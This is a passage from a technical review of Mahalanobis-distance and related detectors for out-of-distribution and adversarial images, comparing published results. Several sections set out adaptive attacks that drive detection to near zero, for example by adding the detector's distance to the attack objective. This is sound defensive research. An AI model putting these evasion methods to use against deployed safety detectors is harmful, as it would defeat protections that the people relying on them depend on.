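Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier, but other class distributions can too. The softmax gives the probability of each class at a given point in feature space but does not limit how often images land there, which is what a density score has to estimate. The term that cancels grows as the features move away from the origin in any direction, and the classifier's output contains no information about it. Lee and colleagues claimed only that the features "might" be Gaussian.

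As evidence, Lee and colleagues used the distances to classify images, assigning each one to the class with the nearest average. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet this was 94.1% accurate, compared with 93.6% for the softmax, and on CIFAR-100 it was 77.9% accurate, compared with 78.1%. It did worse on ImageNet with an 18-layer ResNet, at 63.3% compared with 68.7%. These results show that the images of each class cluster around their average. They are weaker evidence that the clusters are Gaussian, because classification depends only on which average is nearest, while detection depends on how far away it is.

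### Input pre-processing and the sum over layers

Lee and colleagues added two techniques to the basic score. In the first, called input pre-processing, the detector changes the image slightly before measuring it:

x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇d²(x))

where d² is the squared distance to the nearest class. This is the same kind of step as FGSM, but it moves the image towards the nearest class average and so makes it look more normal. The step lowers the distance for ordinary and abnormal images alike, so it helps only if ordinary images benefit more. Lee and colleagues found in their experiments that it often separated the two groups better. They chose ε from eleven values between 0 and 0.2.

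The other technique adds up the distances at several layers, with weights from a logistic regression. Each layer has its own class averages and covariance matrix, and the detector finds the nearest class separately at each one, so it does not check whether the layers agree. An adversarial image could be close to its original class at an early layer and to the wrong class at the last, and both distances would be small. Deep nearest neighbours would treat this disagreement as a warning sign.

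Lee and colleagues measured what each technique contributed, using the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers from SVHN as the OOD inputs. They compared the results with softmax confidence and with ODIN, the leading OOD detector at the time. ODIN divides the logits by a constant to make the softmax less extreme. It also adjusts the image slightly to raise the probability of the predicted class.

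| Detector | Detection rate at 95% acceptance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, plain | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| With pre-processing | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| With the sum over layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| With both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The plain score detected far more house numbers than softmax confidence but far fewer than ODIN. With either addition it detected more than ODIN, and with both it missed fewer than 4% of the house numbers.

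However, Lee and colleagues chose ε and the layer weights using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 SVHN images of house numbers, all separate from the test images. The plain score has no settings to choose, so it is the only version of the Mahalanobis detector in the table that was not tuned on SVHN images. The gain from 54.5% to 96.4% therefore comes partly from better techniques and partly from knowing what kind of abnormal input to expect.

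### Results on matched OOD inputs

Lee and colleagues repeated the OOD test with the ResNet and a 100-layer DenseNet, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The OOD inputs included the other datasets in that list, TinyImageNet (a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes) and LSUN (photographs of scenes). They fitted the detector separately for each pair of ordinary and OOD datasets and tuned ODIN on the same pairs. The table gives the detection rates at 95% acceptance for the ResNet.

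| Trained on | OOD inputs | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.6% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 72.5% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 73.8% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 62.7% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 49.2% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 45.6% | 90.9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 79.8% | 98.4% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 82.1% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 77.3% | 99.9% |

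The Mahalanobis detector also had a higher detection rate than ODIN in all nine DenseNet comparisons, though sometimes by a small margin. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and LSUN as the OOD data, it caught 97.2% of the OOD images and ODIN caught 96.2%. When Lee and colleagues fitted the detector on FGSM images instead of OOD images, several of its detection rates fell sharply.

The test was easier than real use in two ways. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) listed Lee and colleagues among several teams that had chosen their settings using samples of the test data, and warned that this makes results too optimistic. Their paper, *OpenOOD v1.5*, presents a benchmark for comparing OOD detectors under the same conditions. They left out the shrunken versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN distributed by ODIN's designers, because resizing had left obvious artefacts that made the images trivial to detect.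 Lee and colleagues had used TinyImageNet and LSUN images from that source. The artefacts do not affect the SVHN results, where the improvement over ODIN was still large for CIFAR-100.

### Results on matched attacks

For adversarial inputs, Lee and colleagues compared their detector with LID and with a combination of kernel density and softmax confidence. They fitted all three on the same attack that they used for testing, with noisy images again counted as ordinary. The AUROCs for the ResNet were as follows:

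| Attack | CIFAR-10, density | CIFAR-10, LID | CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100, density | CIFAR-100, LID | CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 89.9% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| BIM | 82.3% | 96.3% | 99.6% | 83.7% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| DeepFool | 81.1% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 80.2% | 72.0% | 85.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 55.9% | 82.2% | 95.8% | 77.4% | 78.7% | 91.8% |

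Across both network designs and all three datasets, the Mahalanobis detector had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was DeepFool on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, where LID scored 85.1% and the Mahalanobis detector scored 83.4%. The largest gains came on the Carlini-Wagner attack, which made the smallest changes to the images. The paper's introduction describes the rise to 95.8% on this attack as an increase in the detection rate at 95% acceptance, but the results table shows that the figure is an AUROC. The share of attacks caught at a practical threshold could be considerably lower than 95.8%.

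LID's 82.2% on the Carlini-Wagner attack is also much lower than the 98.9% that Ma and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. The two experiments used different networks, attack settings and layers. Lee and colleagues calculated LID only at the end of each block of layers, as they did for their own score, and so left out the softmax layer, which was the most informative in the earlier experiment. Their comparison is fair in that both detectors used the same features, but it may understate what LID could do.

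Lee and colleagues also tested LID on OOD inputs, which Ma and colleagues had not done. LID performed worse than Mahalanobis distance on every pair of datasets, with both network designs. Only Mahalanobis distance performed best on both tasks in this comparison, which supported the claim that one method could handle both. But Lee and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each kind of abnormal input, so they had built many detectors of the same design rather than one that caught everything. The attacks in the table were also oblivious, and the separate test against an informed attacker used images resembling random noise instead of altered photographs.

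### Similar classes and relative Mahalanobis distance

Most later work on the score concerned OOD detection. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found that it worked well on OOD images very different from the training data but often failed on similar ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the OOD inputs, the score's AUROC was 74.9%, lower than the 80.1% for softmax confidence.

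They traced the problem to features that carry no information about the class. The squared distance is a sum over every direction in feature space, and each direction adds about 1 for an ordinary image. In the CIFAR-100 network, OOD images had larger distances than ordinary images in the 120 directions where the features varied most. The two kinds of image looked the same in the remaining directions, and random variation there partly hid the difference in the first 120.

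Ren and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation with two classes and 1,024 features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The class averages were −1 and +1 for one feature and 0 for all the others. The OOD points had averages of −3 and +3 for that feature, so they were typically eight standard deviations from the nearest class average, which adds about 64 to the squared distance. The other 1,023 features add about 1,023 to every point's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45. This variation makes a difference of 64 hard to detect, and the AUROC was only 83.1%.

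Their solution was to subtract a second distance:

relative distance = d_c²(x) − d_0²(x)

Here d_0² is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the average of all the training data, computed with a covariance matrix that ignores class labels. A feature that does not depend on the class has nearly the same average and variance in both calculations, so its contribution cancels. In the simulation, this raised the AUROC to 100%.

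The improvement on real data was smaller. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 74.9% to 81.0%, and with the two datasets swapped it rose from 88.5% to 89.7%. On DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria it rose from 53.1% to 69.0%. In all three cases the relative distance beat softmax confidence, but by less than 3 percentage points. With a large vision transformer pre-trained on other images and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the relative distance did worse than the original distance, with an AUROC of 93.1% compared with 94.4%. Ren and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning had removed most of the uninformative features.

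Zhang and colleagues later compared these versions on common test sets. They chose the settings using OOD images from classes that did not appear in the test. The table gives the AUROC for near and far OOD images.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
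| Neighbour distance | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| Mahalanobis, plain | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Mahalanobis, sum over layers | 60.4% | 73.9% | 49.7% | 67.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 77.0% | 86.4% |

The sum over layers was one of the main improvements in the original experiments, but here it did much worse than the plain score. The most likely reason is that its weights in the original experiments came from the same OOD dataset as the test images. The networks and OOD datasets also differed, so the table does not prove this. In all four columns, the plain score did worse than softmax confidence and relative distance did slightly better.

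### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

The plain score's performance also varied greatly between networks that were about equally accurate. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested it with two transformers trained to classify ImageNet, using NINCO, a set of OOD photographs checked to contain no ImageNet classes. The score detected 68.7% of the OOD images with one network and only 41.8% with the other, although the second was the more accurate classifier.

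They found that the second network's features violated both of the score's assumptions. The lengths of its 1,024-feature vectors varied widely, both within classes and between them, whereas Gaussian features would give vectors of nearly the same length within a class. The features also had many more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution would have. Some classes varied more than others, so a single covariance matrix fitted many of them badly. The features of the first network, where the score worked well, came close to meeting both assumptions.

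Variation in the length of the feature vectors distorted the score, because images with longer vectors got larger distances whether or not they were OOD. Plain images, such as a single block of colour, tend to activate the network weakly and so produce short vectors. The detector therefore accepted some images that should have been very easy to reject.

Müller and Hein divided each feature vector by its length before calculating the averages, the covariance matrix and the distances. Sun and colleagues had scaled features the same way for neighbour distance. Scaling raised the second network's detection rate on NINCO from 41.8% to 68.7%, matching the first network's rate without scaling. In a separate test with 17 kinds of synthetic image, the original score missed more than 10% of the images in ten kinds, while the scaled score missed no more than 10% in any kind.

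Across 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets, the average detection rate at 95% acceptance was as follows:

| Detector | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 47.3% |
| Neighbour distance | 51.1% |
| Mahalanobis, plain | 57.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 58.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, scaled | 61.1% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 65.1% |

Scaling improved the plain score on 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were trained with the same recipe as the network whose features were already close to Gaussian. Mahalanobis++ still missed about a third of the OOD images on average.

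Versions of Mahalanobis distance performed best in most of the ImageNet comparisons by Lee and Kang and by Rozumnyi and colleagues. One version, Mahalanobis++, is now a standard point of comparison. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) uses it as its reference detector, and *MahaVar* (2026) extends it by also measuring how much an input's distances vary across classes. *ReMaD* (2026) adapts the original score to networks pre-trained without a classification task, whose features may not cluster by class.

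Müller and Hein observed that researchers had largely stopped using earlier layers, but *TrustMix* (2026) uses them again. It averages the distances from several blocks of the network, with no weights to fit, and finds that this improves OOD detection in deeper networks. The score is also used with language models. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies it to the features of a model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, and flags any prompt that is far from both classes.

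### Whether the later versions detect attacks

Later papers in this line of work mostly stopped testing detectors on both adversarial and OOD inputs. Ren and colleagues tested only OOD inputs, and Müller and Hein used natural photographs and synthetic images. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) lists the test data used in the original papers on 16 OOD detectors that work with an already trained classifier. Of those papers, only the one by Lee and colleagues (2018) included adversarial images.

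Lorenz and colleagues then tested all 16 detectors, including the original and relative Mahalanobis scores, on oblivious attacks against the classifiers. They used FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and a version of PGD that makes unlimited changes inside a small patch of the image. FGSM and PGD could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC for ResNets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, relative | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, relative | ImageNet, plain | ImageNet, relative |
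|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.5% | 82.7% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 99.95% | 95.2% |
| PGD in a patch | 69.9% | 75.8% | 50.6% | 74.7% | 90.0% | 51.0% |
| FGSM | 79.2% | 80.7% | 51.3% | 79.5% | 52.9% | 73.3% |
| DeepFool | 79.6% | 85.8% | 52.5% | 81.0% | 49.2% | 65.1% |

Lorenz and colleagues credited only the two Mahalanobis scores with even partial success. These scores had their clearest advantage on PGD attacks. On ImageNet, the plain score had an AUROC of 99.95%, compared with 55.7% for neighbour distance and 4.1% for softmax confidence.

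But the plain score was no better than guessing against FGSM and DeepFool on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In the original experiments, FGSM had been the easiest attack to detect, with an AUROC above 99%, but those FGSM images had larger changes, and Lee and colleagues had fitted the layer weights on images from the same attack. The relative score was more consistent on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC between 74% and 82% for all four attacks. A detector with an AUROC in that range would usually miss many attacks at an acceptable false positive rate.

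## Tests of Mahalanobis detectors against an informed attacker

Mahalanobis distance in feature space should be an easy target for an informed attacker. The distance to a given class average changes smoothly with the image, so an attacker can use its gradient to bring the features closer to that average. Kernel density also changes smoothly, but LID and deep nearest neighbours do not.

### Noise images from the original experiments

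Lee and colleagues ran one test with an informed attacker, who knew the classifier, the class averages and the covariance matrix. The attack looked for an image x that minimises

(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

for a chosen CIFAR-10 class c. One version used only the penultimate-layer features, and the other used the features at the end of every block of layers. The resulting images looked like random noise, but the classifier assigned them to class c. The detector still separated them from CIFAR-10 test images, and did so better than softmax confidence, ODIN or LID. Input pre-processing was particularly helpful. Lee and colleagues concluded that their method was robust to such attacks.

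The attack could change the image by any amount, so its failure may mean only that the search got stuck, as in Ma and colleagues' test of LID. The attack's objective also omitted the pre-processing step, which may be why that step helped so much.

The test also did not cover ordinary adversarial examples, where a slightly altered photograph would need to be misclassified and also have features close to those of ordinary images in the wrong class. Results on images that look like noise provide little evidence about whether an attacker can achieve both at once.

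### Copying the features of another image

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Characterize Adversarial Subspaces*, tried two adaptive attacks on Mahalanobis and LID detectors. The first added the detector's score to the attack's objective. They reported, without giving a success rate, that this attack fooled both detectors.

The second attack moved the adversarial image's features towards those of the nearest clean image with a different label, without using the score. This is much like Papernot and McDaniel's attack on deep nearest neighbours. If the match is close, the altered image is about as far from the wrong class's average as the clean image is, so the detector should accept it. The attack fooled the Mahalanobis detector in up to 80% of cases and LID in up to 72%.

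Mao and colleagues proposed a rival detector, a small transformer network that uses the distances and labels of an input's nearest neighbours. The same attack fooled it only 16% of the time. They used feature copying because they could not easily compute a gradient through the choice of neighbours, so a better attack might fool their detector much more often. They did not report the false positive rate or the size of the changes in this test, so the 80% for Mahalanobis does not show how well a detector with a typical threshold would withstand small changes.

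An attack designed for one detector can make another look more robust than it is. Cohen and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 with the attack they had designed for their own neighbour-based detector. The Mahalanobis detector's accuracy rose from 90.7% on ordinary Carlini-Wagner images to 92.3% on images from the new attack, while LID's fell from 91.4% to 89.7%. The attack kept images close to particular training images, which does not necessarily bring them closer to a class average.

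### Heavily altered images that keep their label

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, included the Mahalanobis distance in the attack's objective and measured the effect. The attack changed each image heavily while keeping the classifier's original, correct label, whereas the usual attack changes an image slightly to get a wrong label. It repeatedly adjusted the pixels to keep the classifier confident, and moved the image farther away whenever it came within a set Euclidean distance of the original.

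At a distance of 12, more than 30 times that of Ma and colleagues' Carlini-Wagner images, the CIFAR-10 images looked like coloured noise. In a pilot study, five people labelled 9% of them correctly, compared with 85% of the original photographs. A ResNet-18 still labelled all the altered images correctly with almost 100% confidence.

Borji fitted a Mahalanobis detector to the ResNet-18's penultimate layer and set its threshold on separate clean images, for a false positive rate of 5%. Before any adaptation, the detection rates were as follows:

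| Input | Mahalanobis | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 70% | 53% |
| PGD adversarial examples | 98% | 0% |
| Heavily altered images | 100% | 0% |

On these figures, the Mahalanobis detector looks like a good joint detector. Borji then changed the attack to

minimise J(x′, y) + λ · d(x′), with ‖x′ − x‖ at least the set distance

where J is the classification loss for the correct label y, d is the Mahalanobis distance, and λ is the weight on that distance. The attack succeeds if the classifier keeps the correct label. The table shows the results at a distance of about 12.

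| λ | Attack success | Flagged by the attacked detector | Flagged by a second detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 0% |

A weight of 0.001 reduced detection from 100% to 0%. The attack still succeeded every time, and the images were as far from the originals as before. Such a small weight can matter because the classification loss is close to zero when the classifier is confident, while distances across hundreds of features can be large. The attack failed only at much larger weights, because the distance term was then larger than the classification loss.

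Borji fitted the second detector on different data and did not use it in the attack, but it missed the same images. An attacker therefore needs to know what kind of detector the defender uses, but not its exact averages and covariances. The attack also worked on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, where a weight of 0.001 again reduced detection from 100% to 0% without lowering the attack's success rate.

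### Other detectors and a vision transformer

Borji repeated the test with several other detectors. One measured Mahalanobis distance at an earlier layer and still flagged 22% of the images from an attack that targeted only the penultimate layer. When the attack included the distances at both layers, neither detector flagged anything.

Another detector, which used a separate covariance matrix for each class, flagged 95% of the heavily altered images before adaptation and none afterwards when its threshold was set on images not used to fit it. Borji had first set the threshold on the same images used to fit the detector, which then flagged 100% of the adapted images at every weight. But a covariance matrix fits those images better than new ones, so that threshold was too strict, and the detector also flagged 77% of new, ordinary images.

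A nearest-neighbour detector based on the angle between feature vectors flagged none of the heavily altered images, even before adaptation. The feature vectors of these images pointed in much the same direction as those of the training images. Mahalanobis++ also discards the length of the feature vector, so it might do worse on these images than the plain score, but Borji did not test it.

The original 100% detection rate also depended on the classifier. With a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector flagged only 1% of the unadapted images at a distance of 1, compared with 100% for the ResNet-18. It flagged 43% at a distance of about 12 and 50% at 16. The adaptive attack with a weight of 0.001 reduced the 43% detection rate to zero without lowering the attack's success rate.

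These images are probably easier to hide from the detector than ordinary adversarial examples, which change the pixels only slightly. The attack keeps the correct label, so the features can stay near the average of their original class, whereas a normal attack has to move them to another class. This attack could also change the image almost without limit. The fall to 0% therefore does not measure how many small-change attacks would evade the detector. The 98% detection rate for PGD came from an oblivious attack, and Borji did not run an adaptive version of it. But the experiment does show that an image can have a small Mahalanobis distance without resembling the training data.

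### Small changes to medical scans and photographs

*A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2020) reports a test closer to the usual threat. The attack had to make a classifier give a wrong diagnosis without changing any pixel value by more than 1/256 of the full range. The classifiers diagnosed eye disease from retinal photographs and pneumonia from chest X-rays.

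They first explained why oblivious attacks on these classifiers are so easy to detect. Suppose a classifier has two classes, 0 and 1, and the attacker wants class 1. The gradient of the loss J with respect to penultimate feature z_i is

∂J/∂z_i = (1 − p_1)(w_i0 − w_i1)

where p_1 is the probability of class 1, and w_i0 and w_i1 are the weights that connect the feature to the two logits. The weights are fixed and 1 − p_1 is always positive, so the gradient points in the same direction at every step. The attack keeps pushing the features along one line, and they can end up well beyond the ordinary images of class 1.

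To prevent this, Yao and colleagues modelled the features of ordinary images in the target class at each layer as a mixture of Gaussian clusters. They then added a term to the attack's objective:

Σ_l (λ_l / 2) (f_l(x) − μ_l)ᵀ S_l⁻¹ (f_l(x) − μ_l)

Here f_l(x) is the feature vector at layer l, μ_l and S_l are the mean and covariance of the most likely cluster, and λ_l is the layer's weight. The attacker did not know which detector the defender was using, but each part of the sum is a squared Mahalanobis distance. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) repeats the test on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC before and after adding the new term to a BIM attack. The detectors were supervised and were trained on the attack without this term.

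| Images | Largest pixel change | Mahalanobis, before | Mahalanobis, after | LID, before | LID, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 1/256 | 99.6% | 6.4% | 99.8% | 78.3% |
| Chest X-ray | 1/256 | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/256 | 91.4% | 82.7% | 80.8% | 58.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/256 | 99.0% | 76.4% | 90.3% | 54.1% |

On the retina images, the attack produced a wrong diagnosis in 99.5% of cases. At a false positive rate of 10%, the Mahalanobis detector's detection rate fell from 99.5% to zero. Adaptive attacks designed for other detectors were far less effective against it. Its AUROC was 86.5% under an attack on kernel density and 85.4% under an attack on LID.

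On the X-rays, the detector scored every attacked image as more normal than every ordinary one, because the attack had moved the features unusually close to the average. A defender could catch these images by also flagging suspiciously small distances, but an attacker who knew about that rule could stop at a more typical distance.

The attack was much less effective on CIFAR-10. With changes of up to 8/256, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell by less than 9 percentage points and stayed well above LID's. One likely reason is that features of medical images are easier to manipulate. In a separate test, Yao and colleagues used changes of at most 1/256 to raise the average feature value at a late layer. It rose more than fivefold on retina images but only about 40% on CIFAR-10.

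A larger pixel budget made the oblivious attack on CIFAR-10 easier to detect but the adaptive one harder. This fits the explanation above. With a larger budget, an attack that doesn't account for the detector pushes the features farther from ordinary ones, while an adaptive attack brings them closer.

The remaining AUROC of 76% to 83% does not establish how robust the detector is on photographs, because the attacker used a general model of ordinary features and not the detector's own averages, covariances or layer weights. An attack on the detector's exact score could be stronger. The CIFAR-10 comparison also omits the share of adaptive attacks that changed the label.

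Attackers did not always need access to the classifier either. In another test, they trained their own network with the same design, used it to create attacked images with changes of up to 4/256, and tried those images on the original classifier. On retina images, adding the new term reduced the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC from 100% to 9.1%, although the share of wrong diagnoses also fell, from 83.2% to 68.2%. On chest X-rays with the same network design, the AUROC fell only from 95.4% to 85.9%.

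### Small changes aimed at the OOD decision

A joint detector also has to recognise OOD inputs that someone has altered to look ordinary. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) altered OOD images so that the detector would accept them, and ordinary images so that it would reject them. For a self-driving car, the first attack could make a mailbox pass as a stop sign, and the second could make the system reject a real stop sign.

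Chen and colleagues attacked the Mahalanobis detector by following the gradient of its final output, the probability that the logistic regression calculates from the distances at all layers. This requires full knowledge of the detector, though the attack left out input pre-processing. They found that the detector failed drastically even when the attack took only ten steps and changed no pixel value by more than 1/255. This was easier than a normal adversarial attack because the attacker only had to change the detector's decision and did not need a particular label from the classifier.

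*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) reports the same weakness in detectors built on large vision transformers, which are among the best at recognising OOD images similar to the training data. Small, targeted changes to an image's pixels could switch a detector from confidently labelling it ordinary to confidently labelling it OOD, or the reverse. Averaging the scores of several detectors reduced the problem but did not remove it. Relative Mahalanobis distance also helped when the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and the OOD images came from CIFAR-10, but it made little difference when the OOD images were house numbers.

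## Detectors fitted on clean data only (Gram matrices and JTLA, 2020 to 2021)

LID and Mahalanobis distance gave their best results when the detector was fitted on the same attack or foreign dataset used in the test. Several researchers instead fitted detectors on ordinary images alone, so that they could not overfit to a particular attack. Deep nearest neighbours was an early example. Two later ones, the Gram-matrix detector and JTLA, combine many layers as the Mahalanobis detector does, but without weights learned from abnormal examples.

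### The Gram-matrix score

Sastry and Oore (2020), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with Gram Matrices*, looked for a mismatch between the label a network gives an image and the features that led to that label. If the network labels an image "dog" but the image's features are unlike those of any dog in the training data, the image is probably OOD.

They describe each layer by its Gram matrix. A convolutional layer consists of channels, and each channel holds one feature measured at every position in the image. The entry for channels i and j is

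G_ij = Σ_s F_i(s) · F_j(s)

where s runs over the positions. The entry is large when both channels are strongly active in the same places. The diagonal entries, where i = j, show how active a single channel is. Lee and colleagues had averaged each channel separately, which discards any information about which channels are active together.

Many weak activations can add up to the same entry as one strong activation, and Sastry and Oore found that this let some OOD images pass. They therefore added higher-order versions of the matrix:

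G_ij(p) = ( Σ_s F_i(s)^p · F_j(s)^p )^(1/p)

Suppose two channels both have the value 0.1 at 100 positions in one image and the value 1 at a single position in another, with zeros elsewhere. Their ordinary Gram matrix entry is 1 for both images. At order p = 2, the entry is 0.1 for the first image and still 1 for the second. The detector uses every order from 1 to 10.

During fitting, the detector records the smallest and largest value of each entry among the training images that the network assigns to each class. An entry of a new image adds nothing to the score if it lies within the range for the predicted class. Otherwise it adds its distance from the nearest end of the range, divided by the value at that end. If the range is 4 to 10, a value of 12 adds 0.2 and a value of 3 adds 0.25. The detector adds up these deviations at each layer, divides the total by its average on held-out ordinary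 images, and sums the results over the layers. The division gives the layers comparable weight and replaces logistic regression.

A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 different entries for each order. To save time, the experiments used the sum of each row instead of the individual entries, which changed the results by less than 0.5%.

### What the Gram-matrix detector was tested on

Sastry and Oore used the ResNet and DenseNet networks that Lee and colleagues had released. They tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on samples of each OOD dataset, but used no OOD samples for their own detector. The table gives some of the ResNet detection rates at 95% acceptance. LSUN appears twice because one version shrinks its photographs to 32 by 32 pixels and the other crops them.

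| Trained on | OOD inputs | Softmax confidence | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Gram matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 50.5% | 70.3% | 87.8% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, shrunk | 49.8% | 82.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, cropped | 48.6% | 62.0% | 81.3% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 33.3% | 42.0% | 41.6% | 32.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20.3% | 62.7% | 91.9% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, shrunk | 18.8% | 23.2% | 90.9% | 96.6% |
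| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, cropped | 18.7% | 44.1% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 19.1% | 18.7% | 20.2% | 12.2% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 79.8% | 98.4% | 85.8% |

There were 32 comparisons across both network designs, not counting those that paired CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, which resemble each other. By Sastry and Oore's count, the Gram-matrix detector was best in 22, about equal to the best in 7 and second in 3. This is impressive for a detector with no OOD examples to learn from, but 18 of the comparisons used shrunken images from ODIN's designers, including the versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN whose resizing artefacts make them easier to detect. In the six comparisons between CIFAR photographs and house numbers, the Gram-matrix and Mahalanobis detectors were each best in three. Lee and colleagues had reported a detection rate of 96.4% for their own Mahalanobis detector on the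 first pair in the table. Using that figure would reduce its gap to the Gram-matrix detector to about one percentage point.

The detector did badly on OOD images similar to the training data. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, it caught 12.2% of the OOD images while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary ones.

An earlier version of the paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019), also tests the detector on synthetic images and textures. The detector caught every random-noise image. Averaged over the two network designs, it caught 85.3% of texture images with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and 68.5% with CIFAR-100.

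Sastry and Oore also measured how much each part of the method contributed. Over 24 of the dissimilar pairs, the full detector had an average detection rate of 95.7%. Using only the diagonal entries of the Gram matrices gave 95.4%, so the correlations between channels added very little. Comparing entries with their mean and variance instead of their range reduced the average to 89.9%. They explained that the entries do not follow a normal distribution, so a score based on the mean and variance also penalises ordinary images. Adding up the layers' scores without first rescaling them reduced the average to 90.4%.

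The Gram-matrix detector was not tested on adversarial inputs. The experiments used FGSM images only as an alternative way to tune ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, which made both perform worse. The results therefore support the Gram-matrix method as a detector of dissimilar OOD images, but not as a joint detector.

### JTLA: neighbour counts at each layer

Raghuram and colleagues designed JTLA (Joint statistical Testing across DNN Layers for Anomalies) to detect both adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs. It implements their general recipe for detectors. The recipe could use the Gram-matrix deviation as the statistic at each layer, but in their experiments they used the classes of an input's nearest neighbours, as in the deep nearest neighbours method.

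JTLA first compresses each layer's features with a linear projection designed to keep neighbouring images close together. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet, this reduced the first convolutional layer from 65,536 numbers to 330. At each layer, JTLA then finds the k ordinary images nearest to the input and counts how many belong to each class. The only setting is k, which is fixed at n^0.4, rounded up, where n is the number of ordinary training images. With 10,000 images, k is 40.

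The next step compares these counts with those expected for the predicted class. If π_i is the usual share of neighbours from class i and k_i is the number observed, the statistic is

T = Σ_i k_i · ln( k_i / (k · π_i) )

This is a likelihood-ratio statistic. It is zero when the counts match the expected shares exactly and grows as they depart from them.

Suppose k is 10 and images labelled "gibbon" usually have 8 gibbons, 1 panda and 1 other animal as neighbours. If an altered panda image labelled "gibbon" has 3 gibbons, 6 pandas and 1 other animal, its T is 3 · ln(3/8) + 6 · ln(6/1) + 1 · ln(1/1), or about 7.8. T depends on which classes the neighbours come from, while deep nearest neighbours would only count the 7 that are not gibbons.

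JTLA repeats the calculation for every class the image might really belong to. If real pandas usually have 8 pandas, 1 gibbon and 1 other animal as neighbours, the same image has a T of only about 1.6 for "panda". Its neighbours are therefore unusual for a gibbon but fairly normal for a panda.

### From p-values to a combined value

JTLA then converts each T into a p-value by comparing it with the values for ordinary images of the same class. It can also calculate a p-value for each pair of layers, which is the share of ordinary images that are at least as extreme at both layers. The CIFAR-10 network has 8 layers, counting the input, so there are 28 pairs and 36 p-values in total for each class.

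JTLA combines them by Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms:

ln q = Σ ln p

The combined value q is the product of the p-values. Suppose three layers give an image p-values of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.20 for its predicted class. None is below 0.03, so no layer alone would flag the image at a false positive rate of 3%. Their product is 0.0008. If the p-values are independent, only about 2.7% of ordinary images would have a product this small, so the combined test would flag the image. An image with p-values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 has a product of 0.12, and 64% of ordinary images would have a product at least as small.

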